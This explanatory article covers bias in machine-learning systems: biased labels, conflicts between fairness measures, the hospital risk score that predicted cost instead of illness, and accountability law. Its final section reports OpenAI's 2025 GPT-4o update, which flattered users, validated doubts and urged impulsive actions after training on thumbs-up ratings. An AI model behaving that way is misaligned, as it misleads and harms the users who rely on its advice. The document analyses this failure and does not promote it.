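# Human bias in machine-learning systems and accountability for the harm their errors cause

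## How people's choices enter a machine-learning system, and what accountability means

In machine learning, a computer program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare agencies use such programs to score people and help decide what happens to them. People choose the examples, what to predict and how to use the result, and their mistakes and prejudices can enter the system. Bias here means a systematic error that falls more heavily on some people or pushes outputs in one direction. One program may handle every application an organisation receives, so a single mistaken assumption can affect thousands or millions of people. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, warn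 that AI can amplify discrimination at a speed and scale far beyond those of older practices. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it.

### Learning from labelled examples

Systems that score people typically rely on supervised learning. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. It gathers the records of n past borrowers, its training data. For each borrower, x stands for the inputs, such as income, debts and occupation, and y is the label, the answer attached to the example: 1 if the borrower defaulted, 0 if the borrower repaid. The model is a function f that turns x into a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure adjusts f to make the average loss as small as possible:

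average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a penalty for the gap between score and label, often the squared difference (f(x) − y)². Suppose 100 borrowers have the same inputs, and 20 of them defaulted (label 1). A score of 0.2 for all of them gives a loss of 0.04 for each of the 80 who repaid and 0.64 for each of the 20 who defaulted, an average of 0.16. A score of 0.5 would give an average loss of 0.25, and no single score does better than 0.2. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the general result that under squared loss the best score is always the share of 1s among people with the same inputs. Minimizing the loss does not check whether the labels are true.

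### Where people choose

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow a hypothetical loan system from data collection to daily use and identify seven sources of harm. Some of the most important decisions come before any computation. At what Schwartz and colleagues call the pre-design stage, someone frames the problem and decides that it needs AI, and that framing carries over into later stages.

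The bank has to choose a target, the quantity the model will predict. It wants to predict creditworthiness, but nobody can observe that directly, so it uses a measurable proxy. In the US Federal Reserve data that *Classification* analyses, a borrower counts as a poor performer after falling 90 days behind on at least one account, or after a new collection-agency account or public record. A different cut-off would classify some borrowers differently. A US hospital risk score went wrong in its choice of target because it predicted cost instead of illness.

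A loan default leaves a record, but often a person has to supply the label, which then depends heavily on who that person is and what instructions they follow. Suresh and Guttag describe researchers who studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. These annotators recognised that some phrases that might seem aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

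A model can learn the errors of the people who label its data. In a hypothetical example, a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past verdicts on 1,000 applicants, 500 from the north of a city and 500 from the south. In each half, 100 people would default. The officers identified all 200 of them, but they also distrusted southerners and marked 100 reliable ones as bad risks. A model that reproduces every verdict gets a perfect score on any test that treats the officers' verdicts as correct, yet it wrongly rejects a quarter of the south's 400 reliable applicants and none of the north's. If the bank uses it on 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, it will turn away 10,000 people who would have repaid.

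Adding more data does not correct a model trained on biased labels. Suresh and Guttag contrast two models that failed women. A heart-attack detector missed too many women, and improved once its maker added records of women. A hiring model trained on human ratings of résumés kept underrating women however many the developer added to the data, because the ratings were biased. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) attribute the general weakness to the usual quality metrics, which rest on the assumption that labels reliably represent objective truth.

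Sampling is a separate decision, and more data can be the right remedy when the sample is skewed. ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled pictures, draws about 45 per cent of its images from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Classifiers trained on it did markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture came from Pakistan or India. A bank's own lending decisions also leave a gap in its data, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

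*Classification* explains why leaving sex or race out of a model's inputs tends to fail as a safeguard. When it was written, visiting Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such clue is nearly useless, but a browsing history contains many, and together they predict gender well. A model can therefore reconstruct the missing field from the other inputs. In the invented city, deleting the word "south" would achieve little if postcodes or employers revealed the district.

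People also decide how to measure a model's success. If a fifth of borrowers default, a model that predicts that nobody will is 80 per cent accurate but useless. An overall average can also hide poor performance on a small group. The bank must then choose the level of risk above which it refuses a loan. If wrongly lending and wrongly refusing cost the same, the best threshold is a risk of one half. *Classification* assumes, for illustration, that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, which makes lending profitable only below a risk of one in seven. With the same model, an applicant with a 30 per cent risk would therefore get the loan under the first assumption but not the second.

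People also make choices about how to use a system after its launch. Courts have used risk tools to help set the length of sentences, although the tools were designed to predict future crime. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of mismatch deployment bias.

### Bias, random error and the statistician's "bias"

In everyday speech a biased person is prejudiced. A system can be biased without any such motive behind it, as when a sample happens to leave people out. Random error is different. It may distort any one result but, as Schwartz and colleagues put it, balances out on average. An officer who misreads one form in fifty, with no pattern, makes random errors. The officers who distrusted the south did not. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, give a practical test: a larger sample reduces random error and leaves bias where it was. (Adding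 an under-represented group works because it changes how the sample is drawn, and not merely its size.)

Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly still, to mean the difference between the average value of an estimate and the true value. A model that overstates every applicant's risk by three percentage points is biased in this sense, though it treats all groups alike. A model that overstates risk by five points for applicants in the south of a city and understates it by five for those in the north can have no statistical bias across the whole city and still treat southern applicants unfairly.

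Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "bias". Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski do not call an accurately measured difference between groups a bias, even if it is unfair. Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm include "historical bias", which can arise even from perfectly measured data if the world the data describe is unjust. Maghool and Ceravolo hold that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference. On any of these views, someone must first decide what the system should do, and a computer cannot determine that from the data.

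### Why fairness measures conflict

A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, which here means a reliable applicant marked as a likely defaulter. A false negative is a case it wrongly lets through. The false positive rate is the share of reliable people who are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters who are not. (Some writers on lending treat repayment as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two terms.) Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same actual outcome rate in every group.

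It seems a fair system should equalise all of these. A model might have only two scores, high risk and low risk, and be applied to two groups with different base rates (the share of people who default).

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default (base rate) | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Scored high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Defaulters among them | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
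| Scored low risk | 400 | 800 |
| Defaulters among them | 40 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Calibration is perfect: a high score means a 60 per cent chance of default in both groups, a low score 10 per cent. Yet a reliable member of group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a reliable member of group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who do default, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

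FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in both groups but the default rate is not, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. The bank could cut group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent and keep PPV at 60 per cent, but it would have to flag only 150 people and miss 310 of the 400 defaulters. People with low scores would then have a 36 per cent risk of default in group A and 10 per cent in group B, so the scores would no longer be calibrated.

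The equation explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found recorded reoffending rates of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because those rates differed, a score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's. The gap should be treated with caution because the records count arrests, and Suresh and Guttag point out that heavier policing of minority communities makes arrest an uneven proxy for crime.

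Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores with any number of values. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, scores cannot meet all three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so returning to loan officers would not remove the conflict.

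Better prediction does ease the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that when scores are calibrated over the whole population, miscalibration within groups and error imbalance between groups, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed "total unfairness budget". The budget is the average squared loss times the gap between a group's share of those with the outcome and its share of those without it. In the table the loss is 0.15, and group A supplies 67 per cent of defaulters but 43 per cent of reliable applicants, so the budget is about 0.036. An adjustment that does not change accuracy only moves unfairness from one form to another, while halving the loss would halve the total. The proofs of conflict also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption by letting people's behaviour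 respond to the classifier.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must choose openly which trade-off to make in their own setting. Lenders and applicants may disagree about that choice, since a lender fears unpaid loans and an applicant fears being wrongly refused. Philosophers do not agree on a default either. Lippert-Rasmussen, for example, argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we do not treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. Developers who never consider the trade-off have usually still made a choice, because ordinary training tends to produce approximate calibration by group, as *Classification* notes.

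None of these measures can detect a labeller's error if the labels are assumed to be correct. When the officers' verdicts count as truth, the model of the divided city has a false positive rate of zero in both north and south. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a real case in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until it seemed to reach parity on traditional measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

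### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

Suppose the bank bought its model from a software company. The company is the developer, and also a vendor because it sells the system to others. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system to make decisions. A loan officer who checks each score before a refusal goes out is the human reviewer, and the applicant is the affected person. If a reliable applicant loses a home because of a wrong score, who caused the harm, who is to blame, who must explain and who must pay are separate questions.

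Many people may have helped cause the harm, including a clerk who entered labels exactly as instructed, but causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which a person is to blame for harm that their faulty action caused. The clerk was not at fault, but a manager who ignored a stream of complaints from the south was. The model also helped cause the harm, but it cannot be blamed because, like the bullet in a shooting, it has no intentions.

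The same article uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability to describe the duty to explain. He considers an actor accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to justify itself to a forum, such as a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. The forum can question the actor, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The actor need not have caused the harm. A company officer, for example, may have to answer for it because of the position they hold.

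Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often follows blame, but strict liability makes a party pay without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms with many contributors because victims would otherwise go uncompensated for "bad luck", and because it gives those best placed to prevent harm a reason to take care. The software industry has long objected that legal burdens would stifle innovation. A party can also pay without explaining what happened, as when a bank settles with an applicant and never says how it arrived at the score.

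Blame is hard to place because each stage of development may involve different people, some of them at outside firms whose ready-made models the developer reused. Developers can also excuse errors as expected. The maker of a skin-cancer detector with a stated accuracy of 94 per cent can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent, though people decided that this rate was good enough. In Cooper and colleagues' reading, Northpointe used the conflict between fairness measures as a similar excuse. The theorem behind that conflict is sound, but it does not determine which group will bear the errors. Manufacturers can also shift blame to the human reviewer or user, who may have had little chance to notice the fault.

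A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Some scholars reply that algorithms are only tools and that their human users and makers remain responsible. Others would hold the machine itself responsible in a limited sense. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) surveys this dispute.

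## A US hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and pick out those likely to benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used product gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, but hospitals used the result as a guide to how much care each patient needed.

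The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells to hospitals. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type, including Impact Pro, to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How the score selected patients

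The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White without another race or ethnicity. All were insured, about 71 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves people over 65.

The software scored each patient on the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but the developer had deliberately left out race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

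Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial score this closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its outputs, the target it predicted and data on the patients' later health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions can miss undiagnosed illness in patients who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. From earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in the risk of death, and the gap in blood pressure a 7.6 per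 cent difference.

To find out how the gap affected who qualified, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The second number is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of how a repaired score would perform. The simulation ranked people by conditions already in their records, while a working model has to predict illness in advance. The simulation also only replaced White patients above the line with Black patients below it, although some White patients below the line were presumably sicker than other White patients above it.

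### Why an accurate prediction of cost was a biased prediction of health

The score was roughly calibrated by race for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two results are compatible because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 when they compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

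Two hypothetical patients, Anna and Beth, have the same four chronic conditions, each of which normally adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly bill. Beth, who is White, gets all the treatment her doctors recommend and will cost $8,000. Anna, who is Black, gets less treatment because she cannot easily leave work for appointments, and will cost $6,200. Last year's claims already show this difference, so a model can predict both bills exactly without knowing either woman's race. If the hospital assigns a nurse to every patient with a predicted bill of at least $8,000, only Beth gets one. Anna would qualify only after developing a fifth condition, which would raise her bill to $8,200.

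In general, let b be the cost that each condition adds and g the spending that one group misses out on. If h stands for the number of conditions, the expected costs are

cost (White patient) = b × h(White)

cost (Black patient) = b × h(Black) − g

Two patients with the same expected cost then differ in illness by

h(Black) − h(White) = g/b

In the example, the gap is 1,800/2,000, or 0.9 of a condition. It doesn't depend on how well the model predicts cost, so a more accurate model wouldn't change it. Better prediction reduces the conflict between fairness measures only when the model predicts the right target.

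Equally ill Black patients may have cost less partly because poverty can make care hard to get even with insurance, for example through poor transport or a job that leaves no time for a clinic visit. Race can also matter more directly. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. They also point to doctors' misperceptions of Black patients' tolerance of pain, and to a distrust of the health system that some studies trace to the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government researchers left Black men untreated. They measured the difference in spending but not how much each of these causes contributed to it.

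The same mechanism can affect anyone who gets less care than they need. Obermeyer (2024) also names poorer, rural and less-educated patients in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written evidence to the US Senate.

### Changing the label

The researchers next trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in the label they predicted. The first predicted a patient's total cost, and the second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

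| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models performed similarly by the usual measures. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost lowered the top group's share of spending by 4.4 percentage points and raised its share of illness by 4.3, but it almost doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. A developer who compared only predictive accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer one label to another, and no sign that the choice would determine which patients got help.

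Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a way to detect a bad label before anyone builds the full model. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct patient records, and estimate how many examples it needs to learn each group. If that number differs greatly between Black and White patients with the same label, the label probably applies to different kinds of patient in each group. With 1,024 records and total cost as the label, they found a clear difference between Black and White high-risk patients, with one group needing about 1.4 times as many examples as the other (a difference of 0.47 on a logarithmic scale). With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant.

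That agrees with the original experiment, though it tests the method on a case whose answer was already known. A label that missed the same illnesses in both groups could also pass, so someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether the label captures need. Gulamali and colleagues also use the measure to distinguish a bad label from a shortage of data on one group, which more records may fix.

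### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors also had a say in enrolment. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could in principle have noticed that some with middling scores were very ill. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues that kept the enrolment rate at each score level but picked patients at random within it, the figure was 18.3 per cent. Chance could easily have produced the difference.

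Selecting patients by predicted illness would have made a larger difference. If the hospital had kept the old score but used the researchers' model to choose the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, 26.9 per cent of those enrolled would have been Black. Ignoring the old score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made the share 29.2 per cent. The actual figure depended on administrative matters, such as which clinic a patient attended, as well as on doctors' decisions. Still, human review at this hospital removed very little of the bias. Later research on hiring, discussed below, found that reviewers often follow biased recommendations.

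### The case for predicting cost

Insurance claims record every patient's costs precisely, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Saving money was also one of the programme's aims. The hospital's contracts made it bear some of the financial risk of these patients' care, and it was reasonable to think that those with the highest future bills had the most to gain from the programme. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had also built similar tools. When the Society of Actuaries, a US professional body, evaluated ten of the most widely used risk scores, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

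The weakness in this defence is that care management programmes do not reduce spending overall. Evidence reviewed by Obermeyer and colleagues suggests that they mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital concerned only with money therefore had reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. In the label experiment, the top group selected by predicted avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 per cent of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7 per cent when selected by predicted total cost, and included about 50 per cent more Black patients. The developer had an ordinary reason for its choice, and the result could be biased without anyone intending to discriminate.

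### What one hospital's data can establish

Insured patients at a single hospital cannot represent the country. The manufacturer partly addressed this limitation by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the United States, and it found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

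The national data did not cover uninsured people or those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and the gap among them may be larger or smaller. Both analyses also assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from care management, as hospitals do when they use these scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated who would have gained a place, but did not measure how much healthier it would have made them.

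### Would it help to include race?

Removing race from a model is a common remedy for bias. Impact Pro's developer had already left race out, but the score was still biased because it predicted cost instead of illness. In other medical scores, leaving race out can itself disadvantage Black patients.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. A family history of the disease normally means a higher risk. But Black participants were more likely to say they did not know their family history, and less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9 per cent against 8.4), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. Having no recorded family history is therefore somewhat reassuring for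 a White patient, but for a Black patient it may only mean that no doctor asked or that the patient had no way of knowing.

A model that cannot use race has to give a reported family history the same weight for everyone. The race-blind model in the study estimated that a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by a factor of 1.26. With race added, the factor was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02, almost no increase, for Black participants. The model with race also estimated that, among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of White participants.

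The new model ranked Black participants by risk only slightly more accurately. The chance that it would rate someone who later developed cancer above someone who did not rose from 60.8 to 61.1 per cent. The predicted levels of risk changed more. The race-blind model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race improved calibration for both. Black participants now made up 74.4 per cent of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 per cent. People in that half would be the most likely to be offered screening if doctors followed the score.

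This does not justify adding race to every medical score. Some existing race adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs about biology, and Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help when the label is biased. Impact Pro's label was cost, and Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so a cost model given their race might learn to lower their scores further. In the cancer study, the label was the disease itself and the fault was in an input. Developers therefore need to check the label before they decide whether to include race as an input.

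### The New York inquiry

On October 25, 2019, the day after the study appeared, New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that they relied on a state law that prohibits insurers from using or promoting a discriminatory algorithm.

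UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that the score was only one of several things hospitals should consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

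The first part of the reply is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because the bias arose from predicting cost accurately. The appeal to doctors' judgement is weak given the enrolment figures, at least for the one hospital that researchers examined. The appeal does raise a fair question, which the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard put to Fierce Healthcare, about whether the tool or the hospital's use of it was at fault. Burghard noted that good practice is to combine several kinds of information when choosing patients.

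Responsibility for the error depends largely on what the vendor told its customers. A hospital that buys a spending forecast and treats it as a measure of need has made its own mistake, but it has less chance to notice if the vendor describes the forecast that way. Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many developers still presented cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

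The New York regulators do not appear to have published any finding, penalty or settlement, so it is unclear whether the company satisfied them, changed the product for New York customers or heard nothing more. The researchers reported that they were working without pay to help the manufacturer improve later versions, but this does not establish what hospitals went on to use.

Pressure also came from Congress. In *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth. Obermeyer later credited these letters with "a great impact", but also testified in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. At the same hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Wyden complained that the federal health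 department did not really oversee such systems.

In 2024, New York State's financial regulator issued guidance in which it told insurers not to use outside data or AI systems unless a thorough assessment showed no unfair discrimination between similar people, Newsday reported. If the assessment reveals a disproportionate effect on one group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative. The guidance applies to companies the regulator supervises, which include some health insurers, so it does not establish what a hospital must do when it buys a score.

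### The federal duty on hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban, in 45 CFR 92.210, to the tools hospitals use to support decisions about care. Organisations that the rule covers must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

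In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not on the full list of voided provisions in the official notice, which states that the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against racial discrimination.

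The duty falls on the organisation that uses the tool. A hospital that receives federal money must therefore answer for a score even though the vendor chose the label. To meet that duty it needs to know what the score predicts, and a check for race among the inputs would have cleared Impact Pro. Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that public health programmes pay only for tools whose developers state plainly what they predict, and that evaluators test the predictions on independent data, both overall and for each protected group. Such a test needs only the tool's outputs, so vendors could keep their methods secret. (Obermeyer co-founded a company, Dandelion Health, that offers a free testing service of this kind.)

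A July 2026 change makes enforcement harder to predict. HHS removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. In US law, disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that HHS didn't invite public comment and that the change took effect immediately. The change was to the Title VI regulations, while 92.210 belongs to the separate rule under Section 1557. But a complaint about a score like Impact Pro would rest on its effects, because nobody has shown that the developer or the hospital meant to disadvantage Black patients. It is uncertain whether HHS would still pursue such a complaint under Section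 1557.

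## Chatbots: what they learn from their raters and their makers

Impact Pro's developer took its label from existing insurance bills. A company that builds a chatbot has no ready-made record of which answers are good, so it asks people to rate them, and the chatbot learns to give answers those people tend to like. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

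### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue any passage but does not reliably answer questions, so developers then put it through post-training. They usually train it to imitate good answers, then use preference training to adjust it towards answers that are rated highly by people or by models that predict people's ratings.

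In the standard method, the chatbot writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices train a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score r. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

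Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a gap of 1 means 73 per cent. Training minimises the average loss, which for each comparison is

ℓ = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, because a chatbot that pursues the score without limit can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this tuning is

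new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A praises the plan and answer B points out the flaw. Raters slightly prefer praise and choose A 55 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns to score A higher than B by log(55/45), or about 0.20. Before tuning, the chatbot gives each answer half the time.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Praise after tuning |
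|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The chatbot reproduces the raters' split when the penalty is 1, but with weaker penalties it praises nearly every flawed plan, even though the raters were almost evenly divided. A real chatbot has many more than two possible answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of them.

### The update to GPT-4o

OpenAI combined several reward signals, which covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each rating applies to a single answer instead of comparing two, but it influences training in the same way, by raising or lowering the reward.

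Using the ratings was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

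The business-plan example shows how this can happen. Let the main signal favour the candid answer by 0.15 and user feedback favour praise by 0.20, with a penalty of 0.1. If user feedback counts at half weight, the chatbot praises the flawed plan 38 per cent of the time. At full weight, it does so 62 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not include the real weights.)

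OpenAI acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user rates an answer within seconds, long before finding out whether the advice was good. A thumbs-up is therefore an imperfect proxy for a useful answer, much as a medical bill is for illness.

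OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-4o in several ways before launch, but none of the tests it required measured sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec discouraged the behavior. The results of its standard evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm done by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.

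The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and user preferences, and it had just trained the model to do well on those ratings. A flattering model would therefore pass, just as the model that copied the biased loan officers passed a test based on their decisions.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model. In this case, some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the quantitative results looked good. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

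OpenAI began the release on April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not state in either account how many of them received answers from the faulty version, or whether anyone was harmed.

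OpenAI accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was its responsibility. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, to test specifically for sycophancy, and to announce even small updates, which it had not done in April. This is a fuller explanation than UnitedHealth gave of its hospital score. But OpenAI chose what to explain, and accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question the explanation and pass judgement, which the lawsuits over GPT-4o may provide.

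### Whose judgement a label records

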